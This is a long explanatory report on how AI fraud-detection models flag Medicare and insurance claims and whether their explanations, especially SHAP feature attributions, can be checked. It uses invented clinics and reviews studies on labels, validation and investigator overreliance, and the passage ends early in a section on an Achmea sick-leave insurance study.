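# Explaining AI healthcare fraud-detection decisions, and whether the explanations can be checked

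## How claims are flagged, and who needs an explanation

Health insurers and public health programmes pay doctors, hospitals, laboratories and equipment suppliers in response to claims, which are requests for payment that name a patient, a service, a date and an amount. Fraud detection is the search for payments obtained by deceit. Medicare is the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with long-term disabilities. It pays more than a billion claims a year to more than 1.4 million providers, according to GAO's *Medicare* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress. Nobody can check that many claims by hand, so payers run statistical models over them, and people review what the models flag.

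A fraud-detection model flags claims or providers for review, but a flag is not a finding of fraud. Most of the people who then have to act on the flag, defend it or contest it have no training in statistics. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain to them why a model produced its output. An explanation can be easy to read and still give the reader no way to check whether the flag is right.

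### From claim to consequence

Alder Street Physiotherapy is an invented clinic. In spring it treated 50 patients and billed for 600 visits at $100 each, or $60,000. In summer it treated 80 patients and billed for 2,400 visits, or $240,000. Visits per patient rose from 12, the median for similar clinics, to 30.

Medicare first runs each of those claims through prepayment edits, automated checks that deny a claim if, for example, it lacks required data or pairs two services that a provider may not bill together. Alder Street's claims pass because they are complete and the service is covered. GAO reports that trained clinicians and coders read the medical records behind fewer than 1 percent of claims at this stage.

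The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, monitors 4.5 million claims a day with its Fraud Prevention System. The system groups its alerts by provider, ranks them by risk and passes them to regional contractors, according to CMS's privacy assessment, *Fraud Prevention System 2.0* (2024). It runs about 250 models a day, a CMS official said in FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*. Some models use machine learning, while others look for a sudden spike in billing, compare a provider with its peers or apply a fixed threshold.

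The models mostly score providers rather than single claims, and CMS officials have told GAO that the agency has no authority to deny a claim on analytics alone. The model flagged the Alder Street clinic because of a pattern across 2,400 visits. It did not flag any single visit, so a person who has to decide about one visit cannot get the answer from the score.

Staff at five regional contractors then sort the leads and open a case where they suspect fraud. They interview patients and staff, visit premises and review records. GAO describes the models as a road map for this work, since the pattern behind a flag shows investigators what evidence to collect. Sarah Harvey, a GAO director, told FedScoop's audience that a person has to consider the full context before CMS stops a payment.

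The case can end in several ways. CMS may keep paying. It may hold a provider's claims until someone has reviewed the medical records, then deny claims that fail the review or have no records. It may recover past overpayments, suspend payments while the investigation continues, or end the provider's enrolment. Contractors can also refer a case to the health department's inspector general, and from there it may reach prosecutors. According to GAO, CMS suspended payments to 1,160 providers between fiscal 2022 and 2024, and law enforcement accepted 709 referrals. The five private insurers GAO interviewed described much the same process, in which analytics produce leads rather than immediate denials.

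Some schemes now submit a huge volume of false claims in a few weeks and collect the money before anyone reacts, so since 2023 CMS and some contractors have run their models earlier, before claims are paid. This saves money when a flag is right, but a wrongly flagged provider loses income before anyone has heard its side.

### Why a flag cannot establish fraud

KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*, a brief from a health policy research organisation, gives the official meanings of four terms that are often confused. An improper payment is one that the programme should not have made, or made in the wrong amount. Fraud means knowingly submitting false information to obtain payment. Abuse covers practices that create unnecessary costs, such as billing for care that the patient did not need. Waste is overuse of services. According to CMS, the difference between fraud and abuse depends on facts,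 circumstances, intent and knowledge.

Alder Street's summer billing fits all of them. If the therapists never gave most of the visits and the owner knew, it was fraud. If they gave every visit but the patients needed far fewer, it was abuse, or waste if the therapists did it out of habit. If the care was sound but a therapist forgot to sign the treatment notes, the payments were improper but nobody was dishonest. The billing could also have been entirely proper. A rehabilitation hospital in the next town may have closed, and 30 of its stroke patients may have moved to Alder Street for 60 sessions each while the 50 existing patients went on having 12 each, which also comes to 2,400 visits.

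Claims could look the same whether they reflect error, waste, abuse, fraud or valid care. *Explainable unsupervised anomaly detection for healthcare insurance data* (De Meulemeester, De Smet and colleagues, 2025), written from inside Belgium's largest health insurance fund, reports that billing data alone hardly separate these categories. *Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Review* (Park and Brociner, 2026), a preprint from the company Falcon Health, lists innocent causes that produce the same statistical change as overbilling: a doctor changes employer, a new billing code replaces an old one, a practice adds a service, or the insurer sees only part of what the practice does.

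GAO defines fraud as obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, which means making material false statements with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of their falsity. No field on a claim records these states of mind, and GAO notes that intent may be difficult to determine even after investigators detect suspicious activity. GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud* explains that, under the law, agency officials decide whether a payment was improper, but only courts or other adjudicators decide whether it was fraud.

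The distinction also matters for the headline figures. KFF estimates improper Medicare payments at $63 billion in 2026 and warns against treating this as an estimate of fraud. GAO (2026) gives $186 billion for the whole federal government in fiscal 2025, and the same caution applies. GAO says there is no reliable estimate of fraud in Medicare specifically. Jeneen Iwugo, acting director of CMS's anti-fraud centre, said in FedScoop that her office still has $100 billion in fraud to capture, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's statement.

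Providers need to know whether they are suspected of error or fraud. A clinic told only that it is "suspicious" does not know whether to look for a missing signature or hire a criminal lawyer. In November 2026 CMS proposed a set of rules called CRUSH (Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026), reads the proposal as exposing organisations to repayment demands for paperwork and eligibility errors as well as for intentional fraud. The National Alliance for Care at Home, a provider group, had already asked CMS to reserve the word "fraud" for intentional misconduct, according to Home Health Care News' *CMS Releases CRUSH Proposed Rule Following Home-Based Care Advocacy* (2026).

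### How models produce flags, and how methods explain them

A classifier learns from past cases. Its developers give it the billing records of many providers, each labelled as fraud or not, and it fits a formula that separates the two groups. Given Alder Street's features (measured inputs such as visits per patient), it might return a score of 0.87, where 0.70 triggers a review. Its accuracy depends on the labels, which expert investigators have to produce. This is slow and costly, and investigators can label only the kinds of misconduct they already know about. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that some providers with inappropriate billing will therefore be labelled as clean in the training data.

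An anomaly detector needs no examples of fraud. It measures how much a provider differs from the others, so it can catch a scheme nobody has seen before. It will also flag legitimate providers whose work is unusual, such as the only clinic in the county that treats stroke patients. Contractors told GAO that they involve medical coders and health professionals in model design to help avoid such errors, since a clinician can recognise when a rise in billing merely follows a seasonal illness.

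A small sum can be as unusual as a large one, so a payer may also want to weigh the money at stake. Park and Brociner rank each provider from 0 to 1 on how unusual a change is and again on how many dollars it involves, then multiply the two ranks and take the square root. A change ranked 0.99 for unusualness but 0.25 for dollars scores √(0.99 × 0.25), or about 0.50. They state that this score is not a probability, but a reader who sees "0.87" beside a clinic's name will very likely take it for one unless someone explains otherwise.

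Explanations of such outputs fall into two families. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model has produced its output. An interpretable model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Post-hoc methods dominate in neighbouring fields: Arias-González, Serrano-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in accounting and financial auditing*, reviewed 85 studies, which were not about health claims, and found SHAP and LIME the most common techniques. They also list unstable explanations among the unsolved problems. For Alder Street, the main types would look like this:

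- Feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. If the average clinic scores 0.10, the method might add 0.50 for visits per patient and 0.27 for growth in billing, which makes 0.87. SHAP calculates the shares with a formula from game theory, and LIME fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour near this one case.
- A rule states a condition and whether the provider met it: more than 25 visits per patient in a quarter. GAO gives a real example, claims for more than 24 hours of care in a single day.
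- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ. With 18 visits per patient and the other inputs unchanged, Alder Street would have scored below 0.70.
- An interpretable model might be a points table, with two points for more than 25 visits per patient, two for billing that more than doubled, one for a recent change of owner, and a review at four. Alder Street has four, and anyone can redo the sum.

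*A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics* gives a health-insurance example of the points-table approach from Albania. It presents a score that is "decomposable by construction", unlike anomaly scores that need a separate explanation afterwards.

### Six readers with six jobs

The investigator has to decide whether to open a case and what to ask for. Park and Brociner design their provider profiles for this job. They treat the amount billed for a service as the provider's total billing multiplied by that service's share of it, which separates growth from a change in what the provider does. One nurse practitioner in their Medicare data went from $6,256 to $1.08 million, with 98.2 percent of the new amount in skin grafts that had not appeared in the earlier billing. The profile shows how the billing changed, but the investigator still has to find out what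 changed in the practice. At Alder Street, the same split would show a fourfold rise in total billing and no change in services, so the investigator would need to find out who the extra visits were for.

She can also check the billing against information outside the model, such as the staff roster. If a visit takes 45 minutes, 2,400 visits take 1,800 hours, or about 138 hours a week over the quarter. That is 69 hours a week each for two therapists or 35 each for four, and the roster would show how many there were. According to Park and Brociner, Hanming Fang and Qing Gong used this kind of arithmetic on Medicare data and identified roughly 2,300 physicians who billed for more than 100 hours a week.

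A medical reviewer is a clinician or coder who reads the records and judges whether a single service, such as one patient's forty-first session, was reasonable and necessary. The clinic's score doesn't help with this judgment, and it may do harm if it inclines the reviewer to assume that a sparse treatment note is false. The reviewer needs a list of the visits in doubt and the coverage requirement that each may have failed.

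An accused provider must be able to answer the accusation. It cannot rebut "unusual billing pattern", but it can answer "30 visits per patient against a median of 12 at these comparison clinics" by replying that those clinics treat sprained ankles. Full disclosure could, however, help fraudsters avoid detection. Contractors told GAO that fraudsters switch to other services once investigators catch on, and a counterfactual that names 18 visits as the safe number would show them how to avoid being flagged. This is a much stronger objection to publishing thresholds in advance than to giving a provider whose payments have already stopped the facts about its own claims.

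Investigators interview patients to learn whether visits took place. Some schemes bill under stolen patient identifiers, and patients may lose their care when a provider is investigated. Instead of a score, patients need to see what the clinic billed in their names and to know whether their treatment will continue. Two nursing-home and assisted-living associations raised continuity of care in their response to the CRUSH proposal, Home Health Care News reports.

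The programme manager has to decide which models to keep and how many leads the staff can work through, and one clinic's explanation is of little use for that. If visits per patient drives the score at Alder Street, the manager should want to know whether it also drives the score at every stroke clinic in the country. A judge has to decide whether someone knowingly made a false statement. For the judge, the flag is at most the reason the investigation began, and its explanation is useful only as far as it leads back to records and testimony.

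"Clear" therefore means something different for each of them, though the same five elements recur. These requirements are inferred from their jobs, and actual judges or patients might well weight them differently if surveyed.

| Reader | Facts relied on | Comparison made | Rule or threshold | Uncertainty | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 80 patients, 2,400 visits, $240,000 | The clinic's own spring quarter; clinics with similar patients | Score of 0.87, review from 0.70 | How often flags like this lead nowhere | A nearby closure; a longer staff roster |
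| Medical reviewer | Date, diagnosis and notes for each visit | The visit against the coverage requirement | The requirement, in words | Whether a missing note means a missing visit | Signed treatment notes |
| Accused provider | The claims and dates in question | Which clinics count as peers, and why | The rule at issue, or a plain statement that there is only a pattern | Suspicion or finding | The records to send, and by when |
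| Patient | Visits billed in her name | Her own calendar | None needed | No finding yet against the clinic | Her word that the visits did or did not happen |
| Programme manager | All of the model's flags over a period | Flags against the results of review | The cut-off and the workload it creates | Missed cases and wrong labels | Another cut-off or peer group |
| Judge | Records and testimony behind the flag | Care billed against care given | The legal test for a knowing falsehood | The model's error rate, and what it had no data on | Evidence of an innocent cause |

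### Four meanings of "validated"

A vendor or agency that calls its explanations validated could be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model did. An engineer can test this by lowering Alder Street's visits per patient, running the model again and checking whether the score falls as the attribution implies. Even if it does, a new recruit who sees "PT_UTIL_Q +0.50" on the investigator's screen may misread it as a 50 percent chance of fraud. A fluent sentence about "phantom visits" would be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, but not faithful, because the model had no data on whether any visit took place.

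So the developers rewrite the line to say that 30 visits per patient, against 12 at similar clinics, raised the score more than anything else. She now understands it and can repeat it to a colleague, but her decision may be no better. She could already see the 30 in the billing table, and a tidy reason may make the matter feel settled and lead her to recommend a suspension without phoning the clinic. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Testing whether explanations reduce or increase overreliance requires comparing people's decisions with and without explanations on cases where the answer is known. Some of the strongest experiments of this kind come from payment fraud and clinical diagnosis, not health claims.

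Suppose instead that the explanation does help. It shows her that the growth comes from 30 new patients with 60 visits each, so she asks where they came from, learns about the hospital closure and drops the case. The explanation improved her decision even though the flag was wrong. Something similar happened in Belgium, where a model tested by De Meulemeester and colleagues ranked a general practitioner near the top of its list. The explanation, together with simple billing statistics, let the insurer's experts see at once that the doctor ranked high because of work mainly spent assisting at orthopaedic operations in hospitals. The pattern was real and new to the experts, but the researchers add that by itself it "does not indicate fraud or waste".

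Whether a flag is correct depends on what it was supposed to detect. Alder Street's billing was unusual but not fraudulent, so an anomaly detector was right to flag it and a fraud classifier that scored it 0.87 was wrong. It is seldom known whether a real provider committed fraud, because few cases reach a court and the substitutes for a court's decision are poor. CMS judges its models partly by the administrative actions that follow their leads, and it counts a case as linked to the Fraud Prevention System even when the system's information "may not materially contribute" to the investigation or the action.

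Lists of sanctioned providers have a similar weakness. Park and Brociner checked their rankings against 83 providers whose Medicare enrolment CMS later revoked. Six of them appeared in 1,000 reviews from the top of the ranking, 218 times the rate of random selection. But CMS had revoked five of those six enrolments over on-site reviews or reporting duties and only one for abusive billing. Of all 83 providers, only two had lost their enrolment for billing abuse or false information.

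## Shapley-value explanations of health-claims models

Researchers who want to explain a complex health-claims model usually turn to SHAP, which borrows a rule that game theorists devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A fair division is hard to find because what one player adds depends on who is already in the team. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Line up the features in every possible order, reveal them to the model one at a time, and record how far the score moves when a given feature appears. The feature's share is the average of those movements:

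φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Here n is the number of features and the sum runs over all n! orderings. P is the set of features that come before feature i in an ordering, and v(P) is the score when the model knows only the features in P. *UbiQTree*, a study of uncertainty in explanations, uses this form. Ebinezer and Krishna (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost, Bi-GRU with attention*, sum over sets of features instead:

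φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, so both formulas give the same answer.

Mill Lane is a second invented clinic. An invented model scores clinics from 0 to 100 on two features, visits per patient (A) and the share of claims that use top-priced codes (B), and flags any clinic that scores 50 or more. Mill Lane scores 10 when the model is given neither feature, 30 when it is given only A, 20 when it is given only B, and 70 when it is given both.

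| Order | What A adds | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| B first, then A | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The two shares sum to 60, the rise from 10 to 70. Shapley values always add up this way, which is much of their appeal because no part of the score goes unexplained.

An investigator might see "visits per patient +35, top-priced codes +25" on her screen. She will probably read these as two separate reasons to suspect the clinic, but neither feature alone would have triggered the flag. Many visits alone raise the score from 10 to 30, and expensive codes alone raise it to 20. Adding these two effects to the starting score gives 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. The remaining 30 of the 70 points come from the combination of many visits with expensive codes, and the formula gives half of them to each feature. Mill Lane's flag depends on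 that combination, which the screen does not list separately.

The shares also don't show how the score would change if one feature were ordinary. Suppose the clinic shows that its patients need many visits, and the investigator subtracts A's share of 35 from the score of 70. She gets 35, but the model's score without A is 20.

### What the shares depend on

Most models cannot run with half their inputs missing. To calculate a score with some features "unknown", SHAP software replaces those features with values from a background dataset, a comparison group of other providers that the developers choose. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021), which covers fraud models in general, says an explanation depends partly on this dataset.

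The choice of comparison group can change the shares a lot. The shares of 35 and 25 compare Mill Lane with ordinary physiotherapy clinics. Suppose the developers instead compare it with stroke clinics, which all have as many visits per patient as Mill Lane but use ordinary codes. The starting score is now 30, because the comparison clinics also have many visits. Visits per patient gets 0, because learning it doesn't change the score, and top-priced codes gets 40, because learning it raises the score from 30 to 70. The clinic, the model and the final score of 70 are unchanged. Both sets of shares are correct. The first set explains why Mill Lane scores above an ordinary clinic, and the second explains why it scores above a stroke clinic. A provider who sees only "+35" cannot tell which comparison it has to answer.

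Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the developers add dollars billed per patient, which rises and falls with visits per patient, and the model treats a high value of either as the same signal. Mill Lane still scores 70. Averaged over the six possible orderings, visits per patient now gets 15, dollars per patient gets 15, and top-priced codes gets 30. The codes have moved from second place to first because the developers added a feature that duplicates the signal from visits per patient. An investigator who starts with the largest share would now start with the codes. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), which deals with payment fraud, reports the same weakness for correlated transaction features. Filling in one feature at a time can also create providers that could not exist, such as a clinic with 30 visits per patient and the billing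 of a clinic with 12. The training data contains no such clinic, but the model's score for one still enters the average.

Fraud cases are rare, so developers often generate artificial ones to balance the training data. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026), another payment-fraud study, cites a warning from Zafar and Wu that doing this before separating the training data from the test data distorts SHAP's comparison group. It also cites Awasthi's concern that SHAP explanations can vary from one run to the next. In clinical research, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) reports that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients close to a model's decision boundary. If claims models behave in the same way, the least reliable explanations would be those for providers who score just above the threshold for review.

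Exact Shapley values can be slow to calculate because even twenty features have more than a million subsets, but a version called TreeSHAP computes them quickly for models built from decision trees. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage* describes TreeSHAP's output as the type of evidence an auditor requires. That output is an exact account of the model's arithmetic, but an auditor usually needs to know about the provider.

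A SHAP value describes an association inside the model. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a high value may come from a proxy for an unmeasured factor and need not indicate a cause. For example, visits per patient may raise Mill Lane's score because the clinic treats stroke patients and the model has no feature for strokes. A value of "+35" means that the feature made the clinic more unusual, if the model is an anomaly detector, or more similar to providers labelled as fraudulent, if it is a classifier. Either way, the value does not show whether the visits took place.

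### General practitioners in Belgium

De Meulemeester and colleagues give the fullest account of SHAP in use at a health insurer. They used data from the Christian Health Insurance Fund, which has more than 4.5 million members. The data covered 12.9 million medical acts by 11,851 general practitioners, each with more than 50 entries a year in the fund's records. Experts at the fund helped them reduce hundreds of features to 66. Of these, 54 were categorical, such as the type or place of a treatment, and one of the 54 had 159,155 possible values.

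Models usually take categories as yes-or-no columns, one for every possible value, which here produced 191,707 columns. The researchers instead represented each category by three numbers, based on which categories tend to occur together in the same medical acts. Averaging these numbers over each doctor's work gave 234 columns. No investigator could interpret the three numbers, but Shapley values add up, so the researchers could sum the values of all the columns that came from one original feature. The expert then sees a single figure for "discipline", which shows that discipline mattered but not which discipline it was.

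The researchers ran 15 anomaly detectors. Some measure how far a doctor is from the most similar doctors, others how easily random splits of the data separate a doctor from the rest, and others how badly a doctor fits a learned picture of normal practice. They tested the detectors on 38 doctors whom the fund already knew for excessive use of certain billing codes, and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a known case above a randomly chosen other doctor. Guessing gives 0.5. With the yes-or-no columns, 13 of the 15 detectors scored 0.60 or less. With the three-number version, the best two reached 0.82.

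An AUC of 0.82 means that, on average, 18 percent of the 11,813 other doctors, or about 2,100, rank above a known case. An investigator with time for only the first hundred names could therefore miss many of the 38 known cases, although the average doesn't show how many ranked near the top. The test also covers only behaviour that the experts had already recognised. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the other doctors probably include further anomalies, which count as mistakes in the AUC when a detector finds them.

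After each detector ranks the doctors, the researchers calculate SHAP values only for those at the top of its list, because the calculation is slow. They put the doctors flagged by the most detectors first. They then rescale the SHAP values, average them across all the detectors and plot them in one chart. The expert sees this chart alongside ordinary statistics for the most important features: how the doctor's work is split between categories, how the amounts compare with the average for all doctors, and which billing codes the doctor used.

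The averaged chart is easier to read than fifteen separate ones, but it does not describe any one detector. If one detector flagged a doctor only for where he worked and another only for the size of his bills, the average would give each factor half the weight, though neither detector relied on both. De Meulemeester and colleagues recognise that detectors can flag the same doctor for different reasons, but prefer the average because it gives a better overview. That is reasonable for an investigator deciding where to look first, but the average would be a poor basis for telling the doctor why a particular detector had flagged him.

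The evidence from expert review is the case of a general practitioner who assisted at orthopaedic operations. Discipline, location, subcategory and total billing had high shares in the SHAP chart. Ordinary statistics then showed which discipline and location were involved, and the billing codes included knee and hip replacements. The detectors also flagged several other general practitioners with the same pattern.

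SHAP directed the expert to the right features, and the expert then learned about them from the counts. A plain list of the features on which this doctor differed most from his colleagues might have worked as well. The researchers did not compare experts who had the SHAP chart with experts who had only the statistics, or test whether the shares accurately described the detectors. They worked on pseudonymised records as a proof of concept and never re-identified anyone, so no investigator could ask the doctors about their work. One well-chosen example is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the workflow helps experts make informed decisions about possible fraud.

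Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, ranked US hospitals using 11.2 million Medicare claims for inpatient stays in 2017. One part of their system looks for rare patterns among more than 40,000 diagnosis and procedure codes. To explain this detector's scores, they fitted a regression to predict them and ran SHAP on the regression. The resulting shares describe the regression, so they are only as good a guide to the detector as the regression's predictions are.

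Another part of the same system works without SHAP. It finds hospitals that offer similar services or treat similar patients, compares how often each hospital uses each payment code, and multiplies the differences by the codes' average prices. The result is the hospital's excess spending per claim in dollars, which an auditor can trace to particular codes. However, on the known cases, this detector did about as well as sorting hospitals by average payment. Shekhar and colleagues say their explanations cannot provide evidence that meets legal standards and should serve as starting points for investigation.

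### What a fraud label records

A classifier needs thousands of labelled cases for training, and in US research many of the labels come from a government list that serves another purpose. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar (2023), in *Data-Centric AI for Healthcare Fraud Detection*, built their training data from public CMS files for 2013 to 2019, which summarise what each provider billed in a year for doctors' services, prescription drugs or medical equipment. The files do not record who committed fraud, so the researchers matched provider numbers against the List of Excluded Individuals and Entities, the health department inspector general's list of people and firms that federal health programmes may not pay.

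The inspector general excludes providers on many legal grounds, and Johnson and Khoshgoftaar kept the seven they considered indicative of fraud. Several clearly are, such as a felony conviction for healthcare fraud, but the seven also include a conviction for patient abuse or neglect and the loss of a professional licence. A doctor convicted of neglecting a patient therefore counts as a fraud case in the training data even if all her bills were accurate. The researchers also marked all of an excluded provider's earlier records as fraudulent, so a doctor excluded in 2019 has a fraud label on her billing from 2013. Similarly, most of the revoked providers in Park and Brociner's top rankings had lost enrolment for reasons other than abusive billing.

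Other errors label fraudulent providers as honest. The current exclusion list omits providers whom the inspector general has since reinstated, so studies that relied on it treated them as honest for the whole period studied. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar recovered old versions of the list from the Internet Archive, which raised the number of labelled providers from 4,355 to 5,046. This method can't correct the labels for fraud that investigators never found.

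Wrong fraud labels and undetected fraud can both distort a test of a detector, as an invented example shows. Among 1,000 providers, 20 commit billing fraud. The authorities catch and exclude five of them, and exclude five honest billers for other reasons. If exclusions serve as fraud labels, the data contain ten labels, half of them wrong, and 15 undetected frauds. A perfect detector that flags exactly the 20 real frauds would match only five labels, so researchers would report that 25 percent of its flags were correct and that it found half of the fraud. A model that flags exactly the ten excluded providers would score 100 percent on both measures while missing 15 of the 20 real frauds.

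SHAP explanations reproduce these errors. A share of +35 from a classifier trained on exclusions means that the feature made the provider look more like those the authorities had excluded. If investigators have concentrated on high-volume practices, high volume will look like a sign of fraud in the explanations, even if smaller practices cheat just as often. An explanation can therefore describe the model accurately and still mislead the reader, because the model learned to predict exclusion rather than fraud.

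Shekhar and colleagues checked their ranking of hospitals against thousands of Justice Department press releases. About one in 20 hospitals was named in the releases, compared with 21 of the 50 ranked highest, roughly eight times the rate for random selection. The researchers call this a lower bound on the fraud they detected, because the department cannot pursue every case. That holds only if the named hospitals committed fraud, and of a kind that the detectors pick up. But a lawsuit contains only allegations, and a hospital accused of paying kickbacks counts as a correct detection even if it ranked high for unusual coding.

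Some studies use labels generated by a model. *Exploring a Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which examines billing by mental healthcare providers, evaluates its models partly on these "pseudo-labels" because genuine labels are scarce, and applies SHAP to the results. A high score on pseudo-labels shows that two models agree. SHAP can explain what drives that agreement, but neither the score nor the explanation provides outside evidence about a provider.

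### How the classifier studies tested their explanations

Johnson and Khoshgoftaar used SHAP to describe the model as a whole. They averaged the size of each feature's share over the data and listed the top 20. The number of services, the number of patient services per day and the amounts paid ranked highest, and they called these key predictors of Medicare fraud. Given the labels, "predictors of exclusion" would be more accurate. They did not explain individual flags or test whether the shares were right, and they recommended a fuller analysis of feature importance for future work.

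The list is still useful to a programme manager, who can see that one of the top 20 features is the provider's gender and ask whether the model should use it. It would be much less useful to an accused provider, because the researchers dropped the codes for individual procedures and drugs before training to keep the data manageable. An explanation of their model could show that a provider billed for many services, but not which ones.

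In early trials the model reached an AUC above 0.99, which made the researchers suspicious. The data held several yearly records for each provider, and the usual random split put some of a provider's years in the training set and others in the test set. The model could therefore recognise a provider it had already seen and repeat the label. When the researchers kept all of a provider's years together, the best AUC for doctors' services fell to 0.9536. A SHAP chart would probably not have exposed the fault, because the model was recognising providers by their volumes, payments and patients. The chart would have listed those same features, which look like sensible signs of fraud.

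Even with a score of 0.9536, the model produces many flags to explain. The data for doctors' services contain 8.67 million yearly records, 3,954 of them labelled as fraud. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the model flagged 84.84 percent of the labelled records and 4.28 percent of the rest. That is about 3,350 matches and 371,000 other flags, or one match in roughly 110 flags. SHAP could produce as orderly a chart for each of the other flags as for the matches, though some of those flags may be undetected fraud.

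Sakil, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Medicare Fraud Detection with a CNN-Transformer-XGBoost Framework and Explainable AI*, combined two kinds of neural network with a set of decision trees and used SHAP to keep the combination interpretable. Their features include graphs of which providers treat which patients and patterns over time. The system reached an F1-score of 0.92 on test data from a Medicare provider dataset, and 0.92 again on a second dataset of healthcare providers. F1 combines the share of flags that match a label with the share of labelled cases found. Sakil and colleagues say that explainability techniques enhance trustworthiness, but the results in their summary cover prediction and computing time, not whether the explanations are accurate or whether anyone used them.

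Manyike and Paepae (2026), in *Enhancing healthcare insurance fraud detection using explainable ensemble machine learning*, used Shapley values in a way they could check. They worked with 16,000 public reimbursement records, 5 percent of them labelled as fraud, and combined the outputs of 12 classifiers. They used SHAP to explain claims and also to measure how much each classifier contributed to the combined result. They then removed five classifiers identified as redundant and tested the system again. Its main scores held up, with 42 percent less computation. This is evidence that the classifiers' SHAP values were informative, because removing classifiers on the basis of those values had the predicted result. It does not validate the values assigned to features such as inpatient drug costs, which Manyike and Paepae found among the strongest predictors. They say the system still needs testing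 on independently adjudicated cases.

Ebinezer and Krishna tested their feature explanations directly, though mostly on invented data. They generated 4,000 insurance claims with medical and financial features and labelled about 18 percent as fraud, using their own rule based on signs such as an unusually high ratio of claim to premium or an odd pairing of diagnosis and procedure. They trained models on five different portions of the data and compared how SHAP ranked the features each time. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. They also compared SHAP's ten most important features with those from permutation importance, a method that scrambles one feature at a time and measures how much the predictions worsen. The two lists overlapped by 80 percent.

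These tests measure stability and agreement, and an explanation can pass both while being wrong. Two methods may share a flaw, and a model may make the same mistake on every portion of the data. Methods also do not always agree this well, and on real claims they can rank features quite differently. Synthetic data allow a stricter test. Ebinezer and Krishna wrote the rule that defined fraud, so they could have scored SHAP on how well it recovered that rule, but neither of their two tests does this.

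Their accuracy figures also conflict, which makes it hard to know how good the explained models were. One table gives the three models AUCs of about 0.98, while another gives the same models AUCs between 0.655 and 0.697. For one of them, the average precision, which summarises how well a ranking puts fraud first, is 0.140, lower than the 0.18 or so expected from a random ranking when 18 percent of the data is fraud. If the lower figures are correct, the stable explanations described weak models. Ebinezer and Krishna also report results on about 200 claims from a public CMS file, but Johnson and Khoshgoftaar point out that CMS's provider files contain no fraud labels, so it is unclear what those results measure.

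### What the field measures

These studies test predictions much more carefully than explanations, which is not unusual. Al-Ansary (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in health insurance fraud detection*, reviewed 33 studies from 2016 to 2025 and counted the performance measures they reported. Recall (the share of labelled fraud that a model finds) appeared in 18 studies, accuracy in 17, and precision (the share of flags that match a label) in 16. All 11 kinds of measure in Al-Ansary's table concern predictions rather than explanations.

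Accuracy is a weak measure even of predictions. In Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's data on doctors' services, a model that classified every record as honest would be 99.95 percent accurate and find no fraud. The highest accuracy in the review is lower, at 99.4 percent. Al-Ansary notes the problem and recommends measures that focus on the rare fraud cases, but only three of the studies reported one such measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

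The review found improved performance in 30 of the 33 studies. Three discussed whether their results would apply in other settings. Al-Ansary cites only two, the Belgian study and the one by Sakil and colleagues, as explicitly addressing interpretability. Nineteen named the size, quality or availability of their data as a limitation, which suggests that researchers know about the label problem even when they assume the labels are correct in calculating their headline scores.

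Al-Ansary graded the studies with the Drummond checklist, which health economists use to assess economic evaluations. The checklist covers costs in detail but has no item on who assigned the fraud labels or whether anyone tested the explanations. By the review's count, 31 of the 33 studies rated "Good". The Belgian study, in which an insurer's experts saw the explanations, rated only "Average" because it lost marks on cost measurement and the treatment of uncertainty.

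Al-Ansary recommends explainable AI partly because it should increase investigators' confidence in automated decisions, which helps only when that confidence is warranted. The review also calls for standard benchmark datasets and for tests on new claims as they arrive. A shared benchmark would make studies easier to compare, but if its labels came from the exclusion list, every model trained on it would learn from the same labeling errors, and the explanations would reflect those errors.

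## The Achmea study: explanations that disagreed and were trusted anyway

Achmea, a large Dutch insurer, estimates that as many as 5 percent of its policies involve fraud, but it detects only a fraction of them. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) describe how the company's fraud experts responded to explanations of a model's output. The model covered sick-leave insurance, so it flagged policies rather than providers' bills for care. But the experts had much the same job as health-claims investigators, since they received a score and had to find out whether there was actual fraud.

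### The model

Achmea trained the model on about 40,000 policies, 129 of them labelled as fraudulent. If the 5 percent estimate held for these policies, up to 2,000 would involve fraud, and more than nine in ten of those would be labelled as honest. Each policy had 49 features, 41 numerical and eight categorical. When the researchers plotted the policies so that similar ones appeared close together, the known frauds were scattered evenly among the rest.

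Achmea's model combined 100 random forests. A random forest averages the estimates of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to a case to reach its estimate. With 500 trees in each forest, the model had 50,000 trees and, by the researchers' count, 1.3 million decisions.

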